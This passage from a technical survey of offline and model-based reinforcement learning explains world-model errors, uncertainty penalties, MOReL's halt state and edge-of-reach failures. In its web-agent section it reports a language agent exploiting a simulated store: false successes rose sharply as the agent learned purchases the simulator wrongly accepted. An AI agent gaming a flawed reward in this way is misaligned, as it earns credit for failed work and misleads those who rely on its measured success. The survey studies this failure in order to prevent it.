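For one-step rollouts, which the experiments used, the second line simplifies to p_1/(p_1 + p_2), where p_1 and p_2 are the model's probabilities for the two outcomes. If the model gives probability 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to staying put, it predicts that a labeller will choose "stays put" 10% of the time. When the labeller does choose it, training shifts probability from passing through the wall to staying put.

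A preference carries much less information than a recorded transition, because it shows only which of two guesses is better. Models trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to learn as much as they did from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW, the full method, therefore starts with a model that has already learned from data and requests labels mostly where an ensemble's predictions disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number of labels was used on rollouts from randomly chosen states. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, but labels spread at random made it worse, apparently because training overwrote things it had already learned.

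All of these labels came from a program with access to the true environment, which compared each imagined outcome with the real one and picked the closer. Human labelers would make mistakes, and they could judge only errors they can see, such as a robot inside a wall. The experiments measured the repaired model's accuracy but not the performance of a policy trained in it. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell has 400 transitions, so at 97.2% accuracy about 11 may still be wrong, and a single wrong transition can create a false shortcut.

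Unlike the other methods, this one uses knowledge from outside the agent's history, because the correction depends on what the labeller knows about walls.

### Robots that train in video models

Two systems from 2026 show how well these methods transfer to real machines, though they differ in the length of their rollouts. Both train policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements.

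Zhu and colleagues start from a real image but have the world model generate the whole attempt, which can run to hundreds of frames. A separate network then judges whether the attempt succeeded. They argue that a short clip often doesn't show whether the robot will succeed, so any reward based on it would be inaccurate and easy to game. To keep long videos stable, they add slight noise to the input frames during training, which prepares the model for its own imperfect output.

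*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that most video models cannot reliably simulate a complete task, so its system imagines at most two short blocks of movement from each recorded state. A learned value model then estimates how much closer the robot has come to finishing the task. Keeping the imagined video short limits the errors that build up in it, but the policy then depends on the value model to detect subtle failures such as a slipping grip.

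Both approaches improved real robots. Zhu and colleagues tested a robot on fitting a square block onto a peg with 5 mm of clearance, running 30 trials per policy. Their starting policy succeeded in 53% of trials. A policy trained directly on 128 real attempts succeeded in 60%, and one trained in imagination, using the same attempts, succeeded in 70%. The last two results differ by three trials, so this is weak evidence by itself. In simulation, with 128 trials on each of four tasks, the three policies' average success rates were 33.6%, 37.3% and 47.1%, and ten times as many real attempts raised the last figure to 57.6%.

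The gains in Yang and colleagues' experiments were larger:

| Task | Starting policy | Best other method | *RISE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks on a moving belt | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing a backpack | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

Nobody has compared the two systems on the same task, so these results don't show how long rollouts should be. Yang and colleagues tested how much real data the policy needs alongside the imagined data. On the brick task, the policy completed 50% of trials when real recordings made up 60% of its training data, but only 5% when they made up 10%. They attribute the drop to the imagined data making the policy forget what it had learned from real recordings. Success also fell, to 30%, when real data made up 90%, probably because the policy had little room to improve on the recordings.

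Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the video model can still produce impossible events in rare situations. *HaWMPO* gives less weight to suspect rollouts, which it detects using three hand-designed signs: mismatched image features, inconsistent depth and departures from the expected path. It can miss hallucinations that show none of these signs.

### Agents that train in simulated websites

Language models can also stand in for an environment. When a software agent clicks a button, a second language model writes the page that the click would have produced. This is inexpensive, and no purchase or deletion is real. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how accurately models do this when given the current state and the environment's rules in writing. According to the paper, success there does not automatically carry over to environments whose rules are unstated. *HalluWorld* found that the frontier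 models of May 2026 were nearly perfect on facts they had directly observed but still made mistakes when they had to work out an action's effects.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how such mistakes affect training. The agent shops in WebShop, an artificial online store, and succeeds only if it buys an item that meets every requirement. A language model with 7 billion parameters simulates the store, writing its pages and judging whether the agent succeeded. The researchers trained agents in WebShop, in the simulator or in both, and tested them all in WebShop.

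| Training | Success after 120 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Store only | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Random half of the tasks in each | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 updates in the store, then a random half in each | 52.5% | 68.5% |

The agent improved a good deal by training in the simulator, but less than it did by training in the store. The best final result came from a mixture of the two that began with real experience. Each figure is based on 200 test tasks, so the sampling error is about 3.5 points, and the score in the last row jumped by 16 points in 30 updates. The mixture's lead over training only in the store is therefore uncertain, though the mixture used 40% less experience in the store.

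The agent also appears to have exploited the simulator. Mao and colleagues replayed simulated attempts in the store and counted false successes, purchases that the simulator accepted and the store did not. Between updates 30 and 75 of training in the simulator, false successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. Training that favours whatever the simulator wrongly accepts should increase only false successes, whereas a general loss of accuracy as the agent changed should increase both errors. Exploitation may not explain the whole increase, because an agent that learns to complete more purchases also gives the simulator more chances to accept a wrong one. The agent's real success rate did rise for at least part of that time, from 29.5% at update 30 to 48.5% at update 60.

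The direction of the errors depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, false failures outnumbered false successes 97 to 45.

The effect of a false success depends on the other attempts at the same task. The training algorithm runs eight attempts and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt really succeeds and seven fail. With equal weights, the success scores 2.65 and each failure −0.38. If the simulator wrongly accepts one of the failures, that attempt and the real success both score 1.73, so the algorithm reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct purchase. If all eight fail and the simulator accepts all eight, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

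The same reasoning suggests where to use a limited number of real checks. Mao and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to estimate each attempt's chance of real success, then used it to pick the groups whose scores a check would probably change most. For a quarter of the groups, they replayed the actions in the store and corrected the rewards, but left the simulated pages unchanged. They started with an agent that had trained for 75 updates in the simulator. By update 120, this method had raised its success rate to 61.0%, compared with 53.5% when they chose the groups at random.

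## Penalising unobserved outcomes

An offline learner can't drive at the wall to find out what happens, but its designer can make untested predictions less attractive. The usual method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates how wrong the model may be about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets how much that counts against the reward. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) introduced the method by adding this penalty to MBPO, which uses short rollouts from recorded states. The policy then trains on r̃ as if it were the real reward.

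Suppose the maze robot starts one cell short of the wall, so the 3-step shortcut crosses it on step 2, and u is zero in the recorded corridors. The shortcut's value in the model falls to 0.729 − 0.81λu, while the longer route round the wall keeps its value of 0.478. The robot takes the longer route once λu exceeds (0.729 − 0.478)/0.81 ≈ 0.31.

### Why the penalised value is a lower bound

The proof swaps the model for reality one step at a time. Imagine that a policy runs in the model for its first j steps and in the real environment after that. With j = 0 it earns its real value, and as j grows without limit it earns its value in the model. Raising j by one changes a single transition, and the resulting change in value depends on

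G(s, a) = E_model[V_real(s′)] − E_real[V_real(s′)]

This is the real value of the state where the model puts the agent, minus the real value of the state where the agent would actually end up. Adding up all the changes gives

V_model(π) − V_real(π) = E[ Σ γ^k G(s_k, a_k) ], averaged over rollouts in the model

In the maze, only the step through the wall contributes to the sum. The model predicts that the robot ends up on the far side, one move from the goal, where the real value is 0.9. In reality, the robot stays at the wall and keeps pushing, which is worth 0. The sum is therefore 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, the shortcut's entire imagined value.

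An agent can't compute G, because G depends on real values, but it can limit G. If real values lie between 0 and c, a model that misplaces a share d of the probability can shift the expected value by at most cd. So if u is at least as large as d for every state and action, and λ = c, the penalty is never smaller than G. It follows that

V_real(π) ≥ V_model(π) − E[ Σ γ^k λu(s_k, a_k) ]

The right-hand side is the policy's penalised value. An agent that maximises it is maximising something that its real performance cannot fall below.

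Yu and colleagues also prove that the chosen policy's expected return is at least that of any other policy π, minus twice π's expected total penalty. The penalty counts twice because the model may undervalue π by up to that amount, and the method then subtracts the penalty as well. The policy that gathered the data should have a small total penalty, since the model learned from the states that policy visited. In theory, the agent should therefore do about as well as that policy or better.

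The bound can be very loose, as NeurIPS's meta-review of *MOPO* (2020) mentions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is c = 9. The model is completely wrong at the wall, so u = 1 and the shortcut's penalised value is 0.729 − 7.29 ≈ −6.6, although its real value is 0. A much smaller penalty, with λu between 0.31 and 0.9, is enough to make the robot choose the right route, even though the shortcut's penalised value is still too high.

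### Three things to penalise

The proof assumes that u is never smaller than the true error, which nobody knows how to guarantee for a neural network. As a substitute, MOPO has each network in its ensemble predict a standard deviation along with the next state, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. So u reflects the noise the networks predict, not how much they disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as ensemble disagreement, which fits many later versions better than the original. In the MOPO experiments, the two kinds of penalty performed about equally on two standard datasets, and predicted noise did better on two tasks that called for new behaviour.

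Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, do without u altogether. Their algorithm lowers the critic's values for imagined steps and raises them for recorded ones. If the critic stores a separate value for each state and action, every update subtracts

β [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / d_f(s, a)

where ρ is how often the policy takes that step in the model, d is how often the step occurs in the dataset, and d_f is how often it occurs in the mixture of real and imagined data used for training. The coefficient β plays the part of λ. If half the mixture is real and the current policy generates the rest, a step that never occurs in the dataset loses 2β, and one that is equally common in both loses nothing. The move through the wall therefore costs 2β even if every network is certain that it works. The drawback is that an unrecorded move costs just as much when the model predicts it correctly.

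A third approach changes the model's predictions. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, alternate between training the policy to raise its value in the model and training the model to lower that value. The model's training minimises

λV_model(π) − Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a), summed over the recorded transitions

The second term keeps the model consistent with the logged data. The robot's log contains no attempt to go through the wall, so this term does not directly preserve the prediction that the robot passes through, and the first term pushes the model towards an outcome that is worse for the robot. In the underlying theory, if the real environment is among the models that fit the data closely enough, a policy's value in the worst of those models is a lower bound on its real value. RAMBO searches for that worst model only approximately.

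### Results on benchmarks and robots

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. The standard test uses a running "half-cheetah", a hopper and a two-legged walker. Each has four datasets, ranging from random movement to a mixture that includes expert behaviour. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. In Yu and colleagues' original experiments, MOPO averaged 36.7 over the 12 datasets, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which has no penalty.

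Rigter and colleagues compared the later methods on a newer version of the same datasets:

| Method | What it makes pessimistic | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Imagined rewards | 34.5 |
| COMBO | Values of imagined steps | 64.1 |
| RAMBO | The model's predictions | 68.9 |
| RAMBO without the adversary | Nothing | 57.9 |

In the last row, RAMBO's code beat MOPO by 23 points without any pessimism, so much of the difference between methods must come from other design choices. Comparisons within a single paper isolate the effect of pessimism better, and in those it added about 11 points for RAMBO and 13 for MOPO. Even that gain may not come entirely from correcting model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that penalty-based methods fail on most of these tasks when the model is perfect and the penalty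 is zero.

A penalty still lets a policy go beyond its data, which is the main reason to prefer it to imitation. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. They also used recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead to train it to run at an angle. MOPO beat the best recorded run at 30 degrees and came fairly close at 45, but at 60 degrees it scored less than half as much as the best recording, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

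The results are worst in AntMaze, the simulated maze where Khassanov measured the gap between imagined and real reward. In Rigter and colleagues' comparison, MOPO scored 0 on all six AntMaze datasets, RAMBO averaged 11 and COMBO averaged 23. The best model-free method averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion that model-based policies may be too aggressive and run into the walls.

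The basic method remains in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with another policy-training algorithm and applies it to real robots. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still measures uncertainty by the largest predicted standard deviation in an ensemble. Other papers build on the adversarial approach. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) pits the agent against a second policy instead of an adversarial model. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises against uncertain transitions and reports the best D4RL average among the methods it compares.

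Results on D4RL may overstate how well all of these methods work. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) also tests on NeoRL, a benchmark whose data come from more cautious policies than D4RL's and are narrower in coverage, as real industrial or medical records might be.

### How well uncertainty estimates track error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured whether u is high where the model is wrong. They first trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and compared its uncertainty with its true error on data that other policies had collected. In a second test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and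 error, where 1 would mean that u ranks all the errors correctly.

| Uncertainty estimate | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One network against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

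The best estimates are informative, but a poor one can leave an agent with almost no protection. The total standard deviation, which combines the networks' predicted noise with their disagreement, did slightly better than MOPO's estimate throughout. For the half-cheetah, but not the hopper, both became much less reliable on policies that exploited the model, which are the ones the penalty is meant to stop.

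Uncertainty tracked the model's error more closely than it tracked distance from the data. This is useful because a model can be accurate in regions the data doesn't cover, and a penalty based only on distance would rule those regions out.

In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues are more pessimistic about MOPO's error estimate. They plotted it against the true error on the jumping task and the task of running at an angle, found that it predicted the error poorly, and suggested that this might be the main reason for MOPO's weaker results there. The original MOPO experiments cast doubt on that explanation. On the jumping task, a version that used the model's true error as its penalty scored 3,819, slightly less than the 4,017 that MOPO scored with its estimate. COMBO scored 5,309 on this task, so its advantage probably has some other source.

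### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. In the robot's log, driving forward nearly always moves it one cell forward. Networks with the same design, trained on resampled copies of that log, may all predict that driving into the wall also moves it one cell forward. Disagreement is then zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ and the shortcut keeps its full value of 0.729.

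MOPO's own estimate can fail in the same way. Movement in the corridors is regular, so each network learns to predict little noise there and may predict equally little at the wall. An error shared by all the networks would also pass the disagreement filter that Liu and colleagues apply to imagined rollouts.

Using a larger ensemble only partly solves the problem. Adding networks makes it more likely that one network's prediction will differ from the others, but they are all missing the same data. Lu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding networks, and the best number depended on the robot, the dataset and the type of penalty.

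### Searching for places where u is too low

Even when u is usually right, a planner favours plans whose error u underestimates, just as it favours plans that the model overvalues. Suppose a maze contains 100 false shortcuts as tempting as the one through the wall, and the penalty is large enough to have a 98% chance of ruling out each one. A robot that considered a single shortcut at random would be fooled 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, a planner that compares all 100 has a 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% chance of finding at least one that the penalty doesn't rule out.

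Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe a penalty is under optimisation. Lu and colleagues also tested how well u picks out the worst 1% of prediction errors. If we draw one step from that 1% and another from the rest, the ensemble's standard deviation is higher for the bad step about 93% of the time. This would be a good result for an alarm on ordinary data, but a planner may steer towards the other 7% of cases.

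The second test captures only part of this effect. The exploiting policies were trained without a penalty, which pushed them towards places where the model overestimated reward, but not towards places where u was too low. Training on penalised reward pushes a policy towards both. The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 on the half-cheetah may therefore understate how much reliability an estimate loses once a policy optimises against it.

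### Proposed repairs

COMBO and RAMBO avoid the problem of shared mistakes by not using the networks to estimate uncertainty. Other researchers keep the uncertainty estimates but use them differently. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that existing penalties are calculated one step at a time and don't account for how uncertainty about the dynamics affects long-term reward. It builds that uncertainty into the objective.

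Penalties do not improve the model. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this becomes a problem if a penalised policy also collects new data, because it avoids the places where new data would improve the model most. The paper studies agents that imitate an expert and can still interact with the environment. Its method trains a main policy that is penalised for uncertainty and a second policy that is rewarded for it, but mainly where the model predicts that the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. The second policy acts in short bursts for a total of 150 steps in a 500-step episode, and only the main policy is used after training. The method imitated experts better for the same amount of interaction, but it does not help an offline learner.

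### Choosing λ without real trials

A penalty that is too small allows exploitation, but one that is too large can stop the agent from acting. Suppose the robot's ensemble gives u = 1 at the wall and u = 0.05 on every corridor move, while standing still is certain and worth 0. The long route now incurs a small penalty seven times. It beats the shortcut only if λ is above about 0.38 and beats standing still only if λ is below about 2.0. The general formula for the lower bound gives λ = 9, at which the robot never moves.

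Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and testing the resulting policies in the real environment, or in a simulator that stands in for it. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues chose MOPO's λ and rollout length this way, testing a few combinations and keeping the one with the best final performance. Rigter and colleagues describe some online tuning as the most common practice among model-based offline methods. But if real trials are too dangerous for training, they are usually too dangerous for tuning too.

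The choice of λ matters a great deal. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each D4RL dataset, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. On the hopper dataset that includes expert behaviour, their implementation of MOPO scored 25 with its original settings and 106 with λ = 39, rollouts of 43 steps instead of 5 and a larger ensemble. In theory, MOPO should do about as well as the data, but with the original settings it fell far short, since simple imitation of the same data scores 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also says that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

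Several rules set the penalty without real trials:

- COMBO tries a few settings and keeps the one with the lowest critic values on imagined steps relative to recorded ones, which suggests that the critic isn't overrating the unknown.
- RAMBO looks at the size and stability of the critic's values during training. Its average score was 65.5 with this rule and 68.9 with online tuning.
- Lu and colleagues adjust λ automatically during training to meet a fixed target for the penalty. With one target for every task and rollouts of 20 steps, they averaged 49.0, against 34.2 for their copy of MOPO.

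These results suggest that a designer can avoid bad settings without running real trials, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark. But every rule relies on numbers computed from the log, the model and the critic, and the automatic rule can't detect that λ is too low when all the networks make the same mistake.

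## Excluding unobserved outcomes

A large enough reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty. In the maze, λu has to exceed 0.31 to keep the robot away from the wall when the goal is worth 1, and 3.1 when the goal is worth 10. With exclusion, the designer decides which actions the data cover, and no reward beyond the wall, however large, can make any other action attractive. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward, with MOReL, which classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown.

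### The halt state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proceed in four steps:

1. Fit a world model to the dataset.
2. Mark each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair counts as known only if there is a guarantee that the model misplaces at most a share α of the probability there.
3. Add a halt state to the model. Every unknown pair leads to it, and nothing leads out of it.
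4. Train a policy in the altered model.

The altered model follows two rules:

next state = halt, if (s, a) is unknown or s is already the halt state; otherwise drawn from p_θ(· | s, a)
reward = −κ in the halt state; otherwise r(s, a)

Suppose the detector marks driving at the wall as unknown. The robot starts one cell short of the wall, drives at it on step 2 and receives −κ on every step from the third onwards. The shortcut is then worth −κ(0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = −7.29κ, while the long route is still worth 0.478, so the robot takes the long route even when κ = 0. Kidambi and colleagues likewise found that the size of κ mattered little in their walking and running tasks, where progress earns positive reward.

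The choice of κ matters more when ordinary steps have negative rewards. If the robot received −1 on each step until it reached the goal, the 7-step route would be worth −4.70. Driving into a halt state with κ = 0 would end the losses after two steps, for a total of −1.71, so the robot would head for the wall. The halt state therefore has to be at least as bad as anything that could really happen.

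### What the guarantee covers

If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, halting forever is the worst possible outcome. Kidambi and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy's value in the altered model can then exceed its real value. If the model has the right starting states, the excess is at most 2γRα/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9, R = 1 and α = 0.01, this limit is 1.8, where values can range from −10 to 10. Unknown pairs add nothing to the excess, because halting forever is never worth more than what would really follow them.

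The altered model can undervalue a policy by much more. If the best real policy needs an unknown action after T steps, excluding that action can reduce the return by up to 2Rγ^T/(1−γ). With the same numbers, the limit is 11.8 for an unknown action after 5 steps and 0.10 for one after 50. Kidambi and colleagues also construct an environment in which every offline algorithm loses almost this much, because the data don't show which actions lead to the reward. A less cautious algorithm could therefore do little better in the worst case.

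### Choosing the threshold

The working version of MOReL trains four networks and uses the largest distance between any two of their predictions as a proxy for the model's true error. It treats a state-action pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold. The guarantee therefore depends on the ensemble. If all four networks made the same mistake about the wall, they would agree, and the shortcut would no longer be excluded.

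Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold relative to the disagreement on recorded pairs. They tested several levels on the simulated hopper, ending the run without a further penalty whenever the policy left the known region:

| Threshold (1 = largest disagreement in the data) | Return in the altered model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
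| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a threshold, the model overestimated the policy's return by 30%. The strictest threshold safely underestimated the return but produced the worst policy. Kidambi and colleagues explain that episodes that end suddenly make it hard to optimise a policy in the altered model.

On the D4RL benchmark, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with about 37 for MOPO and 54.9 for the best model-free method tested. MOReL and MOPO also differ in rollout length and training algorithm, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of using exclusion instead of penalties. Kidambi and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues with MOPO, chose settings by running policies in the real environment.

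### The untried door

Suppose the wall has an unlocked door, and going through it gives a 5-step route to the goal. The model correctly predicts that the door will open, but the robot never tried it in the logged runs. The route's true value is 0.9^5 ≈ 0.590, compared with 0.478 for the long way round. If the ensemble is as uncertain about the door as about the wall, any threshold that excludes the wall also excludes the door. The robot then takes the long route and loses 0.112 in value.

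Under MOReL's definition, a state-action pair is unknown when nobody can guarantee the model's prediction, even if the prediction happens to be right. More varied data would reduce the number of unknown pairs, and so would a model that generalises better, for instance one that represents doors and walls differently.

The quality of the recorded behaviour matters too. With datasets of the same size, MOReL's policy for a simulated four-legged robot scored 3,663 when a partly trained policy had collected the data, but only 1,001 when the data came from random movement.

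### Limiting actions to those in the data

Model-free methods can exclude untested actions without a world model. Q-learning updates its estimate for a recorded step using the best action in the next state, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains why this is dangerous offline. The best-looking action may be one that the dataset never contains, with a value that the critic has simply overestimated. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. A support constraint restricts the choice to recorded actions:

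Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that the dataset contains in state s′

In the cell facing the wall, the maximum is taken only over the moves that the robot made there during the logged runs. The robot never drove at the wall from that cell, so the value of that move is not used.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) prove that this rule gives recorded pairs the same values they would have if every unrecorded pair earned the lowest possible reward and led to a halt state, an absorbing state that also earned the lowest reward. They place several well-known algorithms, including BCQ and BEAR, in the family that uses this rule.

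A strict support constraint excludes more than MOReL does. Suppose the robot has driven north through a cell many times but never south. A good model may predict the southward move reliably from similar corridors. MOReL can then treat the move as known, but the constraint still rules it out.

When states and actions are continuous, almost no state-action pair occurs twice, so a pair has to count as recorded if it is close to one in the data. *SMAC* (2026) describes methods that train the policy to imitate the data's actions as closely as possible, and others that avoid sampling the policy's own actions when computing the update. Kidambi and colleagues object that staying close to the recorded policy can be too conservative. Their method keeps the agent within the known region but lets it act differently from the recorded policy there.

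### Stopping a rollout early

Another option is to stop an imagined rollout when uncertainty becomes too high. Ni and colleagues describe several rules for doing this, including the one in their own algorithm, NEUBAY:

| Method | Uncertainty level that stops a rollout | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| M2AC | Top 25% of the current batch | 10 steps |
| MACURA | 95th percentile of first-step predictions | 10 steps |
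| MOPP | 85th percentile of the dataset | 16 steps |
| TATU | Half the dataset's maximum | 5 steps |
| NEUBAY | The dataset's maximum | The whole task |

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule when training the world model itself. The model stops generating steps once uncertainty passes a threshold, and it trains only on the steps before that point.

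Whether stopping excludes anything depends on the value the algorithm assigns after the last step. If it treats the stop as the end of the task, all later reward is zero. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halt state that gives zero reward. The algorithm can instead treat the stop as an interruption and use the critic to estimate the reward that would have followed.

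In the maze, the second treatment can bring the shortcut back, as one-step rollouts did, if the rollout stops just after the robot passes through the wall. Discarding the uncertain step doesn't solve the problem either, because the critic then has no training data for driving at the wall but still outputs a value for the move. The policy will choose the move if that value is high.

### States at the edge of reach

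A fixed limit on rollout length creates the same difficulty even when the model is certain and correct. In MBPO and its successors, the critic supplies a value for the last state of each short rollout, so stopping at step k does not exclude everything beyond it. Sims and colleagues examined what happens when nothing corrects that value.

They define an edge-of-reach state as one that some policy can reach at step k of a rollout but that no policy can reach earlier. Take a corridor with cells A, B, C, D and E in a row. Rollouts start from A or B, the only cells in the log, and last two steps:

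from A:  A → B → C
from B:  B → C → D

Each arrow is one update, which moves the value of the cell on its left towards the reward plus the discounted value of the cell on its right. C comes last in the upper rollout, but the lower rollout passes through it, so the algorithm updates its value too. D appears only on the right of an arrow. The algorithm uses D's value but never updates it, because the agent never gets to try an action there.

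Suppose D's true value is 0 and the critic initially estimates it as 5. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards along the way, C's value becomes 4.5, B's 4.05 and A's about 3.65. Longer rollouts shrink the inherited error, but only slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a five-step rollout passes back about 95% of the error.

If the values were stored in a table, D's error would stay at 5. But a neural network shares its parameters among all states, so raising the value of C can also raise the value of D, which then raises C again. The policy makes this worse because it chooses the actions the critic rates highest, which lead it towards states whose values are too high.

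States at the edge of reach are likely to be common in practice. Sims and colleagues used rollouts of one or five steps in tasks that can last a thousand. In these states, the agent runs out of steps before it can try any actions in the model, so model-based methods don't solve the problem of unrecorded actions there as they were supposed to.

To isolate the effect, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which a point moves around a plane. The agent trained on the true dynamics, but with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved at first, but then its value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. The agent learned successfully when the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, which required correcting only 0.4% of the states it sampled.

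### Failure with a perfect model

In the decisive experiment, on D4RL, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method, with the simulator's true dynamics and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, including the short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty became zero. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved. The table shows scores averaged over three datasets for each robot and includes their own method, RAVL, for comparison.

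| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets but hardly changed on two of the half-cheetah datasets. The researchers also ran a test on one walker dataset in which they blended the learned model with the true dynamics in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they adjusted λ along the way.

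An engineer who knew the model was perfect could run it for the whole task, which would turn the problem into ordinary online learning. The experiment is informative because it keeps the rollouts short and removes every other difference. It also shows that an engineer who improves the model but keeps the old rollout length may end up with a worse policy.

Sims and colleagues conclude that all methods with penalties based on model uncertainty, including MOReL, would fail in this way. Their experiment does not support a conclusion that broad. Kidambi and colleagues ran MOReL with rollouts of up to 400 or 500 steps, so the original algorithm did not rely on the very short rollouts that Sims and colleagues tested. Ni and colleagues add that MOReL's halt state prevents bootstrapping in uncertain regions, which helps explain why it could use such long rollouts.

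### A check on the rewards

Sims and colleagues also tested the usual explanation directly, using a learned model without any penalty. In these runs, the critic's estimates climbed above 10^10. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100, so an agent would need a reward of about 10^8 on every step to justify such values. The rewards that the agent collected in the model stayed below 10:

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Average true reward |
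|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The model did not predict exaggerated rewards, so they cannot explain the explosion. The check does not rule out that smaller model errors also harmed the policy, because a model can rank two policies wrongly without predicting an unusually high reward.

If penalties address the wrong problem, their success needs another explanation. Sims and colleagues suggest that model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the agent from visiting those states. They found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets between MOPO's penalty and a measure of disagreement about value. These modest correlations fit the explanation but don't prove it.

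### Reach-aware value learning

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), moves the caution from the model to the critic. It trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and updates each of them using the lowest estimate of the next state's value:

Q_n(s, a) ← r + γ min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′))

When rollouts pass through a state, all the critics learn from the same outcomes and their estimates tend to be close, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, they have no outcomes to learn from, and their estimates spread out. If three critics value D at 5, 1 and −2, the update uses −2. An extra training term pushes the critics' estimates apart, so they are less likely to share the same error.

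RAVL kept working with the true dynamics. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 over the 12 D4RL datasets in its main comparison. MOBILE, the best penalty-based method, averaged 80.0, and EDAC, a model-free method that also uses the lowest of several critics' estimates, averaged 76.0. RAVL therefore nearly matched MOBILE without penalising model uncertainty.

The results from images are less clear. On V-D4RL, a benchmark in which agents see pictures, RAVL averaged 37.6 and the method it modifies averaged 35.5, but the variation between runs was larger than this difference. RAVL also kept a penalty on model uncertainty in these tests because it did better with the penalty.

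### Is model error the main problem?

The experiment with true dynamics shows that model error does not fully explain why policies trained in a learned model fail. Model error is the common explanation, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* still gave it in June 2026. A perfect model ranks every pair of policies correctly, so MOBILE's collapse was not model exploitation as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it.

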